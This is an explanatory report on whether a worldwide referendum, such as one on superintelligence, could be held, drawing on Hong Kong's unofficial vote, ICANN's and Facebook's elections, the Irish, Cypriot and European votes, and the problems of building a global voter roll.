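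Gravel relied on the precedent of 1787. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required all thirteen states to agree to any change. The Philadelphia convention nevertheless wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states ratified it. This broke the existing rules, but the opposition faded and the new constitution became law. Gravel expected opponents of his own election to give way too.

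The precedent shows that an unlawful vote can establish a lawful government. But by Gravel's own account, the new constitution became legal because state leaders accepted it. State legislatures had also called the elections for the conventions that ratified it, so existing authorities helped from the start. Gravel's plan needed similar help, because it ordered the Treasury to give the new legislature as much money each year as Congress receives, and officials would have had to agree to pay. No such amendment had passed when he died in 2021.

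The legal theorist Hans Kelsen addressed such cases in his *General Theory of Law and State* (1945). He argued that if revolutionaries take power and people generally obey the new rules, the new order is valid law, but if the revolutionaries fail, the same acts are crimes. On this view, Stark's referendum could become world law only after judges, officials and soldiers began treating it as law. In the case Chandola imagined, where no government supported the referendum, they would not have done so.

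Existing international law offers even less support. Individuals cannot conclude treaties, and Murphy and Organ explain that their actions don't count towards customary law, which comes from the practice of states. Some scholars hope to change this through the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects every citizen's right to take part in public affairs. If that right covered decisions above the level of the state, individuals might be able to make international law. Murphy and Organ take the idea seriously, but they accept that individuals still depend on states for any role in international law.

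A second difficulty is that, even if officials were willing to obey a world vote, nobody would have the authority to choose between rival votes. Stark set the threshold himself, and yes votes from roughly a third of the adults then alive would have met it. Another group could hold its own vote with different wording and a different threshold, get the opposite answer, and also claim to speak for humanity. National constitutions avoid this problem by setting out in advance who may call a vote and what counts as winning, but no earlier rules govern a vote that authorizes itself.

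### Hong Kong's unofficial vote

Stark's website never collected enough votes to put real pressure on a government, but an unofficial vote in Hong Kong in June 2014 did. The Chinese government had said that Hong Kong's people could elect their leader, the Chief Executive, from 2017, but officials insisted that a committee would nominate the candidates. The protest movement Occupy Central with Love and Peace asked the public to choose among three plans, each of which would have let ordinary citizens nominate candidates.

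The University of Hong Kong's Public Opinion Programme ran the vote for ten days online, through a phone app and at about 20 polling stations. All permanent residents aged 18 or over could vote. The organisers announced about 780,000 participants, equal to more than a fifth of the official electoral roll. The most popular plan won 42% of the votes. On a second question, 88% said the city's legislature should veto any government plan that fell short of international standards and denied voters a genuine choice.

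The Hong Kong government replied that the vote had no legal force. On 31 August a committee of China's national legislature ruled that every candidate would need backing from more than half of the nominating committee, and that no more than three could run. Protesters occupied major roads for 79 days that autumn, but the ruling stood.

In June 2015 Hong Kong's legislature rejected the government's plan. This gave the voters the veto they had asked for, although pro-democracy legislators had already promised to vote that way. The voters got none of the three plans, and a committee of about 1,200 people went on choosing the Chief Executive. A sympathetic minority in a legislature can help an unofficial vote block a change, but putting a new system in place takes a majority or the government itself.

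The Hong Kong vote was an imperfect test of Stark's theory, since the organisers asked only which plan the movement should submit to the government. It was also far from neutral, because people who had signed up to Occupy Central picked the three finalists from a shortlist of fifteen. More moderate politicians complained that their proposals had been left out, and the government could point out that most registered voters had not voted.

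In other ways the organisers had advantages that a world campaign would lack, since they worked in one rich city where residents carry identity cards and had a university to count the votes. A larger turnout would have made refusal more embarrassing, but Beijing did not depend on these voters to stay in power. Organisers can also face prison. Benny Tai, a founder of Occupy Central, helped to organise an unofficial primary in 2020 to choose opposition candidates. In 2024 a Hong Kong court sentenced him to ten years for conspiring to commit subversion, because the candidates had planned to use a majority in the legislature to block the government's budget.

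### The proposed UN World Citizens' Initiative

The most developed plan for an official route, the UN World Citizens' Initiative, is much more modest than a referendum. People would collect signatures to bring a proposal before the General Assembly or the Security Council. The campaign groups Democracy Without Borders, Democracy International and CIVICUS launched the idea in 2019, and *A Voice for Global Citizens* (Organ and Murphy, 2019) contains a detailed design. Bummel recommended the plan to the 2021 panel. The initiative is modelled on the European Citizens' Initiative, which the European Union introduced in 2012.

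| | European Citizens' Initiative | Proposed World Citizens' Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers | At least 7 people living in 7 member states | At least 10 people, drawn from all UN regions |
| Signatures | 1 million | 5 million within 18 months |
| Geographical spread | A minimum number in each of a quarter of member states | 0.5% of the population in each of ten states across all regions |
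| Effect of success | The European Commission must explain whether it will act | The Assembly or the Security Council must draft a resolution and vote on it |

The plan's main attraction is that it avoids Article 108. Organ and Murphy propose that the Assembly use Article 22, which lets it set up subsidiary bodies, to create a board to run the scheme. They recommend a two-thirds vote for this, but no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Organisers could speak in the debate on their proposal, and each government would have to publish an explanation of its vote.

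The scheme is in effect a petition with a guaranteed hearing, and governments could still vote no. Even if the Assembly voted yes, its resolution would only be a recommendation. The Security Council could make a binding decision, but any permanent member could veto it. Five million signatures would come from fewer than one in a thousand of the world's adults.

The rule on geographical spread would encourage organisers to concentrate on smaller countries. To count India as one of the ten states, they would need signatures from 0.5% of its population, or about 7 million people, which is more than the total required worldwide. In a country of 10 million, they would need only 50,000. A campaign could therefore succeed without any signatures from India or China.

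The Initiative could still help to bring about a world referendum. It would allow proposals to amend the Charter, so five million people could make the Assembly vote on whether to ask for a world vote on superintelligence. With it, Stark could have collected signatures for his disarmament referendum instead of lobbying national delegations, and every government would have had to answer him in public. The European scheme suggests that the results would be modest. A campaign for a right to water influenced the EU's drinking water law, but its organisers had hoped for much more.

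The UN has not adopted the Initiative. It came closest in January 2021, when a report by its 75th anniversary office recommended a "citizen proposal initiative" or some other permanent means of consultation, as quoted by Murphy and Organ. Democracy International's *UN World Citizens' Initiative* says the report explicitly names the Initiative as a key proposal, which seems to overstate the quoted wording. The governments that negotiated the Pact for the Future then left the idea out.

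Democracy International still lists the campaign as ongoing in 2026, with more than 300 organisations supporting the wider programme it belongs to. But attention has moved to other parts of that programme. The recent news on the campaign's own page, We The Peoples' *A UN World Citizens' Initiative*, is about proposals for a UN parliamentary assembly and a UN envoy for civil society.

Another coalition wants a conference to review the UN Charter under Article 109, and its director, Heba Aly, made the case for one in CIVICUS Lens' *Global governance* (2026). Two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the Security Council's fifteen members can call such a conference, and no state can veto the decision. But any change the conference recommended would take effect only if all five permanent members ratified it.

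## What happened when people in many countries voted on the same question?

Nobody has put one question to the whole world, but since 1998 several organisations and governments have held cross-border votes. ICANN and Facebook opened theirs to internet users almost everywhere, and both later abolished the vote. Governments have had more success with official votes in a few countries at a time, because they already had electoral rolls and had agreed beforehand what effect the result would have.

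### ICANN's worldwide election of 2000

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a non-profit company in California that coordinates the internet's domain names, the addresses that end in .com, .org and so on. It began taking over this work from the US government in 1998. Many users wanted a say in who ran it, and in October 2000 they elected five of its 19 directors. Like a world referendum, this election required a worldwide electoral roll, which ICANN had to build from nothing.

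Anyone with an email address and a postal address could join for free. The board wanted at least 5,000 members before it would go ahead, and the staff designed a registration system for fewer than 10,000. ICANN (2000) reported more than 158,000 applications by the 31 July deadline.

ICANN emailed each applicant a member number and a password, and sent a PIN by post. Applicants had to enter all three on the website to activate their membership. A working postal address is harder to invent than an email address, so the letters made mass fraud harder. But ICANN had to allow several members at one address because relatives often live together. A person with two email accounts could therefore probably have registered twice. Fewer than half the applicants activated their membership, and fewer than half of those members voted.

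| Region | Applied | Activated | Voted | Turnout among activated members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 321 | 130 | 40% |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,397 | 17,745 | 46% |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,519 | 11,309 | 48% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,571 | 1,402 | 39% |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,694 | 3,449 | 32% |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,502 | 34,035 | 44% |

Postal problems caused some of these losses. ICANN addressed every letter in the Latin alphabet, and according to the Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*, undeliverable mail was still coming back months later, especially from China. Other applicants missed the activation deadline or didn't know they had to do anything more.

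The computers also failed. The original system could handle about 100 registrations a day, with peaks of 500. After upgrades it processed more than 24,000 on the busiest day, but an unknown number of people still couldn't get through. ICANN refused to extend the deadline because it would then have missed its target of holding the election that year. On the first day of voting, about 2,800 members got an error message when they tried to vote, though nearly all of them voted later. Another fault blocked voters in the final hour, so the organisers kept the polls open 30 minutes longer.

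### Regional seats and national campaigns

Some users wanted a single worldwide ballot, arguing that the internet has no borders. ICANN instead gave one seat to each of five regions, because its bylaws required directors from all of them. As a result, 130 African voters chose as many directors as 17,745 voters in Asia and the Pacific. Nii Quaynor won the African seat with 52% of the vote, or fewer than 70 votes. Masanobu Katoh of Japan won the Asian seat with 13,913 votes, 41% of the votes cast across all five regions. Katoh's supporters might have dominated a single worldwide ballot.

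Most of those votes came from an organised national effort. *The Public Voice, Legitimacy, and ICANN* (2001), by researchers from several countries in the NGO and Academic ICANN Study, reconstructs it. In May 2000 Japan had only 338 registered members, and some people there feared losing the one board seat held by a Japanese director. Government, industry and internet groups started a registration campaign. Yahoo! Japan ran a banner for the campaign on its front page, and companies emailed their employees, asking them to register and later telling them whom to vote for. By the end of July Japan had 38,931 members.

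China responded with its own membership drive, which included a prize draw for a free computer. Its membership rose from 71 to 33,670 in twelve days. Taiwan's rose from 71 to more than 9,000. Candidates needed endorsements from 2% of their region's activated members to get on the ballot, so the Japanese surge also increased the number of endorsements that candidates elsewhere in Asia needed. A Taiwanese candidate, Kuo-Wei Wu, fell three endorsements short.

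It is hard to say how much of this was improper. Encouraging fellow citizens to register is ordinary campaigning, and the researchers point out that until the 1980s Japanese companies and unions regularly told people how to vote in national elections, which few considered unfair. Pressure from an employer is more troubling. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) quotes an internal document that set a target of 1,500 registrations for the electronics company Hitachi and a quota of three for each office and section. A world referendum would need common rules about what employers and governments may do to bring out voters, but countries have very different ideas of what is normal.

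### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, judged the vote acceptable for an experiment. But its observer found it "virtually impossible to assess the integrity of the voters' list". Nobody proved large-scale fraud or could rule it out. The doubts about the list are more persuasive because the observer had sat on the committee that designed the election, so one would expect a fairly kind verdict.

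The study committee, led by the former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt, concluded a year later that a purely online election of email users could not prevent fraud or "capture", meaning control by one organised group. Adding posted letters on a larger scale might have ruined ICANN financially. The committee proposed that domain name owners who paid a membership fee elect a third of the board. Registrars already knew who these owners were, but the rule would have excluded most internet users.

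In February 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, argued against global elections altogether. Lynn wrote that the world had no "global voting pool" and no consistent way to verify identity, and that a small technical body could hardly create them. He wanted governments to help choose directors instead. The following month the board declined to continue with elections. Its resolution, *ALSC Report and At Large* (2002), described the electorate as "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". New bylaws that December gave users an advisory committee.

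The board also had a self-interested motive for opposing direct elections, since the winners in Europe and North America were critics of ICANN who had reached the ballot through members' endorsements rather than the nominating committee. The NGO and academic researchers had studied the same failures and still favoured direct elections. Even so, the board's practical objection was sound, because the board couldn't show a suspicious loser that each voter was a different person. The Carter Center reported that some people thought what really protected the 2000 election was that the stakes were too low for anyone to bother stealing it, but a vote on superintelligence would not have that protection.

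### Facebook's three votes

In 2009 Facebook withdrew a change to its terms of service after 150,000 users joined a protest group, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), by the privacy group EPIC. The company then promised users a vote on its rules. Consumer Watchdog, an American campaign group, quotes the promise as it stood in 2012: if more than 7,000 users posted substantive comments on a proposed change, everyone could vote on it, and the result would bind Facebook if more than 30% of active registered users took part.

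In the first vote, in April 2009, about three quarters of voters supported Facebook's new terms. About 600,000 of 200 million users (0.3%) took part, but the company adopted the terms despite the low turnout (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*). In June 2012, 342,632 of about 900 million users voted, and 87% of them opposed changes to the privacy policy. Facebook adopted those changes too, saying turnout was too low for the result to be binding.

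The third vote, in December 2012, was on proposed changes that included abolishing user votes. Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice-president for communications, gave the final count in *Our Site Governance Vote* as 668,872 votes from more than a billion users, with 589,141 (88%) against the changes. The result would have bound the company only if about 300 million people had voted within a week, more than twice the turnout of the US presidential election a month earlier. Facebook adopted the changes and held no more votes.

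So all three times, Facebook did what it had proposed, whichever way users voted. It also chose the timing and put several changes into one package, so a user who liked the new privacy rules but wanted to keep the votes could not vote for both. In Facebook's defence, fewer than one user in a thousand took part in either of the 2012 votes, so the results were weak evidence of what a billion people wanted. But the quorum was realistically unreachable, which made the promise of a binding vote almost worthless from the start.

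Lack of publicity can explain only part of the low turnout. Critics quoted in Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012) complained that most users had never heard of the June vote. In December Facebook notified people by email and in their news feeds, but turnout rose only from 0.04% to 0.07%. The subject was also dull. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* estimated in 2009 that it took an hour of eye strain to work out how the old and new terms differed. More people would care about superintelligence, but the organisers would still have to persuade billions of them that voting would change something.

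ICANN's turnout of 44% was far higher than Facebook's, but it was a share of only the people who had taken the trouble to join. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the world's 400 million or so internet users at the time voted, so turnout among everyone affected was lower for ICANN than for Facebook.

### Ireland and Cyprus

Governments have twice held simultaneous referendums in the two parts of a divided island. On 22 May 1998 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland voted on the Good Friday Agreement, a peace settlement that created a power-sharing government in Belfast. The agreement needed a majority in each place. In Northern Ireland 71% voted yes, on a turnout of 81%, and in Ireland 94% voted yes, on a turnout of 56%.

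Northern voters were asked whether they supported the agreement, while southern voters were asked whether to amend the Irish constitution so that the state could join the agreement and give up its territorial claim to the north. The southern vote was legally binding and the northern one was advisory, but the two governments had already promised to pass the necessary laws if both sides voted yes. A world referendum could likewise let each country vote in whatever form its own law recognises, but lawyers would then have to make sure that 195 different ballots meant the same thing.

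Requiring separate majorities mattered because the south had many more voters. In a pooled vote, the agreement would have won with 58% even if every voter in Northern Ireland had rejected it. But the rule did not also require separate majorities of Catholics and Protestants within Northern Ireland, where Catholics voted yes overwhelmingly and Protestants probably did so only narrowly.

On 24 April 2004, Greek Cypriots and Turkish Cypriots voted separately on a UN plan, named after Secretary-General Kofi Annan, to reunite Cyprus after 30 years of division. The plan needed a majority in both communities. About 65% of Turkish Cypriot voters said yes, but 76% of Greek Cypriot voters said no, so the plan lapsed. Turnout was above 80% on both sides.

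Greek Cypriots had several objections, including the continued presence of Turkish troops and limits on the return of property. They also had little to lose by refusing, since the European Union had already agreed to admit Cyprus a week after the vote, whatever the result. Turkish Cypriots had much more to gain, because a no vote on either side would leave the north outside EU law and without most of the benefits of membership. Voters had little time to study the plan, which the UN finished on 31 March and which ran to thousands of pages with its annexes.

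The two communities also disagreed about who should vote. Many Greek Cypriots thought settlers from Turkey should not vote in the north, but the Turkish Cypriot roll included them. The dispute mattered less than it might have because Greek Cypriot voters rejected the plan.

In both places, everyone knew that the existing division would continue after a no. It is less clear what would happen after a no on superintelligence. If countries vote on whether to permit it and one blocks an agreement, developers may carry on building.

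### Twenty-seven elections under shared rules

The election of the European Parliament is the largest official vote held across borders. In June 2024, about 360 million people in 27 countries could vote to fill its 720 seats, and 51% of them did. Each country, rather than a European authority, runs the polling stations, using its own electoral roll and officials. EU law sets a few common rules. All countries must vote within the same four days, use proportional representation, prevent people from voting twice, and withhold results until the last polls have closed.

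EU countries set most of the other voting rules for European Parliament elections themselves. In 2024 people could vote at 16 in Germany, Austria, Belgium and Malta, at 17 in Greece and at 18 elsewhere. Only some countries let citizens abroad vote. Turnout ranged from 21% in Croatia to 89% in Belgium, where voting is compulsory.

This is probably the most practical model for a world referendum, because it would use existing national voting systems and need only a few shared rules. But those rules would be only as effective as the checks between countries. In 2014 Giovanni di Lorenzo, the editor of the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, said on television that he had voted twice, once as a German and once as an Italian. He had apparently not realised that this was illegal.

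Votes also don't count equally. Malta has six seats and Germany has 96, which gives a resident of Malta about nine times as much representation as a resident of Germany. Small countries accepted the treaties partly because of this protection, and they might demand something similar in a world vote.

The European election is a poorer guide to how people would answer a common question, because voters choose among national parties and often use the vote to punish their own government. In 2024, France's governing party did so badly that President Emmanuel Macron dissolved the national parliament the same evening, although the election was for the European Parliament. In a world referendum on superintelligence, voters across 195 countries could easily end up judging their own governments instead of the question.

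### Two UN exercises that resembled votes

Between 2012 and 2015 the UN and its partners ran MY World, which invited people everywhere to pick six priorities for the world from a list of sixteen. Volunteers collected many of the answers on paper, and the organisers counted more than 9.7 million "votes". Education came first and action on climate change came last. The results were meant to inform the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that UN members adopted in 2015, which included climate action despite its last place in the survey.

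The Peoples' Climate Vote of 2024 was much smaller. The UN Development Programme and the University of Oxford had interviewers call randomly generated mobile phone numbers in 77 countries, which together have 87% of the world's population. They spoke to about 73,000 people, and 80% wanted their government to do more about climate change. This is consistent with MY World, because people can want more action on climate and still care more about schools, and a yes-or-no question doesn't measure which matters more to them.

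Despite its name, the Peoples' Climate Vote was an opinion survey. It was a far better guide to world opinion than MY World, even though MY World had more than a hundred times as many participants. MY World's participants were self-selected, meaning they came across it and chose to answer. Most were 30 or younger, and countries with energetic volunteers supplied far more than their share of participants.

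A large number of answers does not cure this problem. Suppose the world's 5.9 billion adults are evenly split on a proposal, and an open online poll attracts two in every thousand supporters but only one in every thousand opponents. The poll will collect almost 9 million answers, and 67% of them will be yes. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for this kind of error in 2018:

error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

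Here N is the population, n is the number of people who answer, σ measures how divided opinion is (0.5 for an even split), and ρ is the correlation between a person's opinion and their decision to answer. In the example, ρ is only about 0.013, which a researcher would normally dismiss as negligible. But the square root is about 26, so the error is 17 percentage points. A random sample of nine people would typically be about as accurate.

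Random selection works because chance decides whom the interviewers call, which makes ρ very small. It is never perfect in practice, because some people have no phone and many others hang up. Researchers can correct for part of this by giving more weight to groups that answered too rarely.

Voters in a referendum also select themselves, but many more of them take part. At India's 2024 turnout of 66%, the same correlation would produce an error of only about half a percentage point. The correlation could be much higher in a real campaign if one side was better at getting its supporters to the polls. Even then, nobody has to estimate what abstainers think, because everyone on the roll has had the chance to vote and it was settled in advance that the votes cast would decide the matter. Facebook's users also had the chance to vote, at least on paper, but turnout never rose above about 0.3%, so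 the company learned little more than it would have from an open online poll.

### How the votes compare

| Vote | Who could vote | Turnout | Legal effect | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN, 2000 | 76,502 activated members | 44% | Filled five of 19 board seats | Servers, posted PINs and checks on the roll |
| Facebook, December 2012 | More than 1 billion users | 0.07% | Advisory unless more than 30% voted | Turnout; the company overrode an 88% vote against |
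| Ireland and Northern Ireland, 1998 | 2.7 million and 1.2 million | 56% and 81% | Binding in the south; advisory in the north, with a promise to legislate | Nothing significant in the vote itself |
| Cyprus, 2004 | About 480,000 Greek Cypriots and 144,000 Turkish Cypriots | Above 80% on both sides | Plan void unless both sides approved | Agreement between the two sides |
| European Parliament, 2024 | About 360 million | 51% | Filled 720 seats | Equal weight for each vote; a common question |
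| MY World, 2012–2015 | Anyone who came across it | 9.7 million answers, with no electoral roll | None | Representativeness |
| Peoples' Climate Vote, 2024 | Only people the interviewers called | About 73,000 interviews | None | No right for everyone to take part |

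## Could every adult be registered once and only once?

ICANN's board gave up on worldwide elections partly because it couldn't show that each voter was a different person, even with only 76,502 members to check. A world referendum would need a roll of about 5.9 billion adults. Governments already have most of them on some list, but the lists vary widely in quality, and the adults missing from them are mostly poor.

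### Three ways to build a roll

Sweden's tax agency keeps a register of legal residents. The election authority draws the electoral roll from it and posts every voter a card, so nobody has to apply. This works well where people report each move, which Swedes do because so much else depends on their registered address. But the register omits people who live in the country without permission, and it still lists some who have moved abroad without reporting it.

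Where no good register exists, officials can go door to door and list who lives in each home. They find people who have never filled in a form, but they tend to miss anyone who sleeps on the street or works away from home for months at a time. The list also starts to go out of date as soon as they finish.

The third method is to wait for people to apply, as most American states do. In the Census Bureau's survey after the 2024 election, only about 74% of adult citizens said they had registered. Those who don't apply are more often young, poor or new to the area. Old entries also pile up as people die or move, since few people cancel their registration when they move. This is rarely an attempt to cheat. In 2012 the Pew Center on the States estimated that American rolls included 1.8 million dead people and that 2.75 million people were registered in more than one state.

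A world roll would have to combine all three methods, since no single one would work in both Sweden and South Sudan.

### Adults without official identification

About 800 million people, or one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank figures in Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*. The total was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset 2021* found that the vast majority lived in lower-income countries in Africa and South Asia, and that around half were children. If around half still are, some 400 million adults have no identification, about 7% of the world electorate. Women are more likely than men to lack identification, according to Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026).

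These estimates can't be very precise because they cover people whom governments have failed to count. For adults, the World Bank relies mainly on surveys.

A person without papers can still vote if the rules allow it. In Canada, a voter with no identification can bring a neighbour from the same polling division to vouch for them. Age is harder to establish. Someone whose parents never registered the birth may not know whether they are 17 or 19, and an official would have to guess.

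### People whom no government lists, or whom two governments list

The UN refugee agency counted about 43 million refugees at the end of 2024. It registers many of them itself, often with fingerprints and iris scans, so it could supply its own list. But a refugee may still be on the roll of the country they fled, where somebody else could vote in their name. Some will refuse to register if they think the list might reach the government they escaped.

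Stateless people have no country of citizenship to register them. Governments reported about 4.4 million of them in 2024, and the UN refugee agency believes the true number is much higher. Many are Rohingya, a Muslim minority to whom Myanmar denies citizenship. A government that has insisted for decades that a group does not belong in the country is unlikely to register its members, even for a vote open to all of humanity.

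Undocumented migrants would often rather the government didn't know about them. If the voter roll were public, the immigration police could use it to find them. The organisers could keep those entries secret, but then the losing side could not check that the people existed.

Dual nationals could end up on two rolls, like the German newspaper editor who voted twice in the 2014 European election. The simplest remedy is to register people where they live, regardless of citizenship. People with homes in two countries could still register twice, and officials would have to compare lists across borders to catch them. If officials treated a matching name and birth date as proof of a duplicate, they would strike off many real voters. China has nearly 300,000 people named Zhang Wei, which is about eleven for every birth date over a span of 70 years.

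Even within the United States, duplicate registrations have been hard to identify. A programme called Crosscheck compared states' voter rolls by name and date of birth. In 2020 Sharad Goel and colleagues estimated that one of its suggested strategies for removing duplicates would have cancelled about 300 registrations used to cast apparently legitimate votes for every one used to cast a double vote.

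Some states hold no national elections. Saudi Arabia has never had one, and Eritrea has had none since independence in 1993. Chinese citizens vote directly only for local congresses. China and Saudi Arabia do keep detailed records of their residents, which would make registration easier. But outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether officials had removed dissidents or added people who did not exist.

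### Western Sahara, where the UN never finished the roll

In 1976 Spain gave up Western Sahara, a desert territory on the Atlantic coast, and Morocco and Mauritania took it over. The Polisario Front, which wants independence for the territory's Sahrawi people, fought them both. Mauritania withdrew in 1979. In 1988 Morocco and Polisario accepted a UN plan for a referendum in which Sahrawis would choose between independence and joining Morocco. The Security Council created a mission, MINURSO, in 1991 to hold the referendum.

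Registering voters looked like the easy part of the Western Sahara referendum, because Spain had taken a census there in 1974 and MINURSO's Identification Commission only had to update it. According to *Counting for Nothing*, Marsai's (2021) history of the commission, the UN at first thought four to six people could do the job.

The census listed 73,497 Sahrawis. Morocco objected that it left out tens of thousands who had fled north in 1957 and 1958. The commission checked older Spanish counts and found that the population had fallen by only a few thousand in those years and had doubled between 1962 and 1963, which suggested that most of the refugees had come home. Morocco did not accept this and submitted a list of 120,000 more names. The new names outnumbered those in the census, so whoever decided which of them to accept would very probably determine the result of the referendum.

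The commission eventually used broader criteria. Applicants could qualify if they were in the census, or if tribal leaders testified that they had lived in the territory at the time and the census takers had missed them. They could also qualify through a father from the territory or through long residence, a criterion Morocco had asked for.

Interviews began in August 1994. The commission could hold at most 1,000 a week, and by March 1995 it had more than 123,000 applications. The UN had also let the two sides hand out and submit most of the application forms. Human Rights Watch's *Keeping it Secret* (1995) reports that, according to a member of the commission, there was therefore no way of knowing who had been left out. Disputes over particular tribes halted the work, and the UN suspended it in May 1996. It resumed in December 1997 after talks led by James Baker, a former US secretary of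 state.

MINURSO's *History* gives the results.

| Group | Interviewed | Admitted | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most tribes, 1994–1998 | 147,249 | 84,251 | 57% |
| Three contested tribal groups, 1999 | 51,220 | 2,130 | 4% |
| Total | 198,469 | 86,381 | 44% |

Marsai puts the number admitted slightly higher, at 86,425 of 244,643 applicants. The dispute over the contested groups was partly about where their members lived. The United Nations reported in December 1999 that, of the 42,774 applicants from these groups interviewed since June, 33,002 were in Morocco.

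The first list drew 79,000 appeals. The commission had interviewed and turned down only 63,000 people, so some appeals presumably came from people who had missed their interview or who objected to someone else's inclusion. Appeals against the second list took the total to about 130,000, and the two sides could not agree on how to hear them. By December 1999 the Security Council saw little chance of a vote before 2002 "or even beyond" (United Nations, 1999), and there has still been no vote.

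Marsai thinks the commission did its job and mostly blames Morocco, which was determined to stop any process that could lead to a separate Sahrawi state. Yabiladi, a Moroccan news site, recalls that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, blamed Polisario for one deadlock because it had rejected members of tribes included in the Spanish census. Both sides seem to have fought over the list because they cared about the result. The commission's files went to Geneva and are now useless as a voter roll because the youngest people listed are about 45. In October 2025 the Security Council called for talks based on Morocco's plan, which offers the territory autonomy under Moroccan rule.

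A world referendum would avoid the worst of this, because nobody would have to prove that they belonged to a particular people. Officials would only need to know that a person was alive, adult and not already registered. But a government that expected to lose could still copy the tactic of agreeing to the vote and then disputing the list for ten years.

### India's roll revision

India's election commission, which has long run huge votes, began a Special Intensive Revision of the electoral roll in the state of Bihar in June 2025 and has since extended it to the rest of the country in phases. Officials take forms from house to house. The commission then publishes a draft roll, hears claims and objections, and issues the final version. According to ANI's *ECI’s Special Intensive Revision of Electoral Rolls* (2026), officials may delete voters who have died, moved or registered twice, or who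 cannot be traced, and they must visit more than once before concluding that someone has gone.

India had good reason to revise its rolls, because millions of Indians move to the cities every year and many stay registered at home. But the drafts left out voters who did not return the form, even if they had voted from the same address for decades. Fatima's *EC offers fresh chance to voters left out of draft electoral rolls* reported that the November 2026 drafts for seven states omitted 45.2 million people who had been on the previous rolls, 20.6 million of them in Maharashtra. Deccan Chronicle's *SC Finally Targets EC’s Flawed Roll Revisions* (2026) put the number in Delhi at 4.7 million of the city's 14.5 million voters, nearly a third.

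Nobody yet knows how many of these omissions are mistakes. Opposition parties accuse the commission of removing poor and Muslim voters to help the ruling party, whose leaders reply that the old rolls were full of illegal immigrants. Dasgupta (2026) argues in *Bihar to Bengal, the great Indian disenfranchisement* that the revision has overturned the principle that a government's legitimacy comes from the will of the people. The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld it.

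The same court has since objected to how the commission carried it out. In October 2026 the judges asked why long-standing voters in Delhi had to reapply on a form meant for first-time voters. In response, the commission let people in all seven states submit the original form late, with an explanation. In November the court ordered it to investigate a batch of suspicious deletion requests in one Delhi constituency. Rediff's *SC directs EC to probe false voter deletion forms in Delhi* (2026) describes allegations that some requests named living voters as dead and that others carried the names of party agents who knew nothing about them.

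So a procedure for cleaning the roll can also be used to attack it. Indian voters can at least challenge the commission in a court that both sides obey. A world roll would need a similar court, with the power to correct the lists of 195 governments before polling day.

### How much damage a 1% error could do

If the organisers listed every adult except the 400 million or so without identification, the roll would have 5.5 billion entries. At 60% turnout, 3.3 billion people would vote, and if yes won by 50.4% to 49.6%, its lead would be 26.4 million votes. If 1% of the roll were wrong, that would be 55 million entries, about twice the winning margin.

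Whether such an error could change the result depends on its type. If the 55 million were real people whom officials had wrongly left out, about 33 million of them would have voted, and 90% of those would have had to vote "no" to reverse the outcome. That is very unlikely if the omissions were accidental, but not if someone chose whom to leave out. False entries are more dangerous, because if the 55 million were dead, duplicated or invented voters, someone could reverse the result by casting "no" votes under fewer than half of those entries.

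The adults without identification matter even more. At the same turnout they would have cast 240 million votes, and the proposal would have failed if about 55.5% of those votes had been against it. These adults are much poorer than the average voter and live mostly in two regions, so they could quite plausibly have differed from other voters by that much.

A fairly bad roll would be good enough for a lopsided vote. If yes won by 60% to 40%, for example, its lead would be 660 million votes. But the organisers would have to build the roll before they knew how close the vote would be.

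### A register that bypasses governments

Organisers who did not trust governments' lists could try to build their own. The best-known attempt is World ID, from Tools for Humanity, a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Users stand in front of an Orb, a sphere that photographs their face and irises. Software turns the iris patterns into a code and compares it with the codes of everyone who has already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person receives a World ID on their phone. The scan itself requires no passport or birth certificate, so in principle a stateless person could enrol as easily as someone with a passport.

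World ID also has two weaker levels of verification, a selfie and a check of a government document, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Neither would be adequate for a world vote, because AI can now fake a convincing selfie and a document check would make registration depend on governments again.

Scanning everyone would require extraordinary accuracy, since each new person's scan has to be distinguished from all the others. If the chance of a false match between two strangers is f, the expected number of people wrongly turned away as duplicates is about fN²/2, where N is the number enrolled. Even if f were one in a trillion, a register of 5.5 billion would wrongly reject about 15 million people, who would need some way to appeal.

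The more immediate problem is that few people have joined. By the company's count, about 17.9 million had signed up by April 2026, which is 0.3% of the world's adults. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* put the number of verified users a year earlier at 12.35 million, against a company target of a billion. At that rate of growth, enrolling every adult would take about a thousand years. India's government has done far better with Aadhaar, an identity number issued to some 1.4 billion people, nearly all after fingerprint and iris scans. But a state runs Aadhaar, and it does not solve the problem of deaths either. In 2025 the authorities had to cancel more than 20 million numbers whose holders had died.

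Several governments have stopped World from scanning. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, lists orders against it in Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines, along with action by the authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia. Regulators in Kenya and the Philippines objected mainly that World rewarded people with cryptocurrency, which in their view meant users had not freely consented. A referendum could drop the reward. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner found the collection of face and iris images itself "unnecessary and excessive", an objection that would be harder to answer. Consent would also mean little if people who refused a scan lost their vote.

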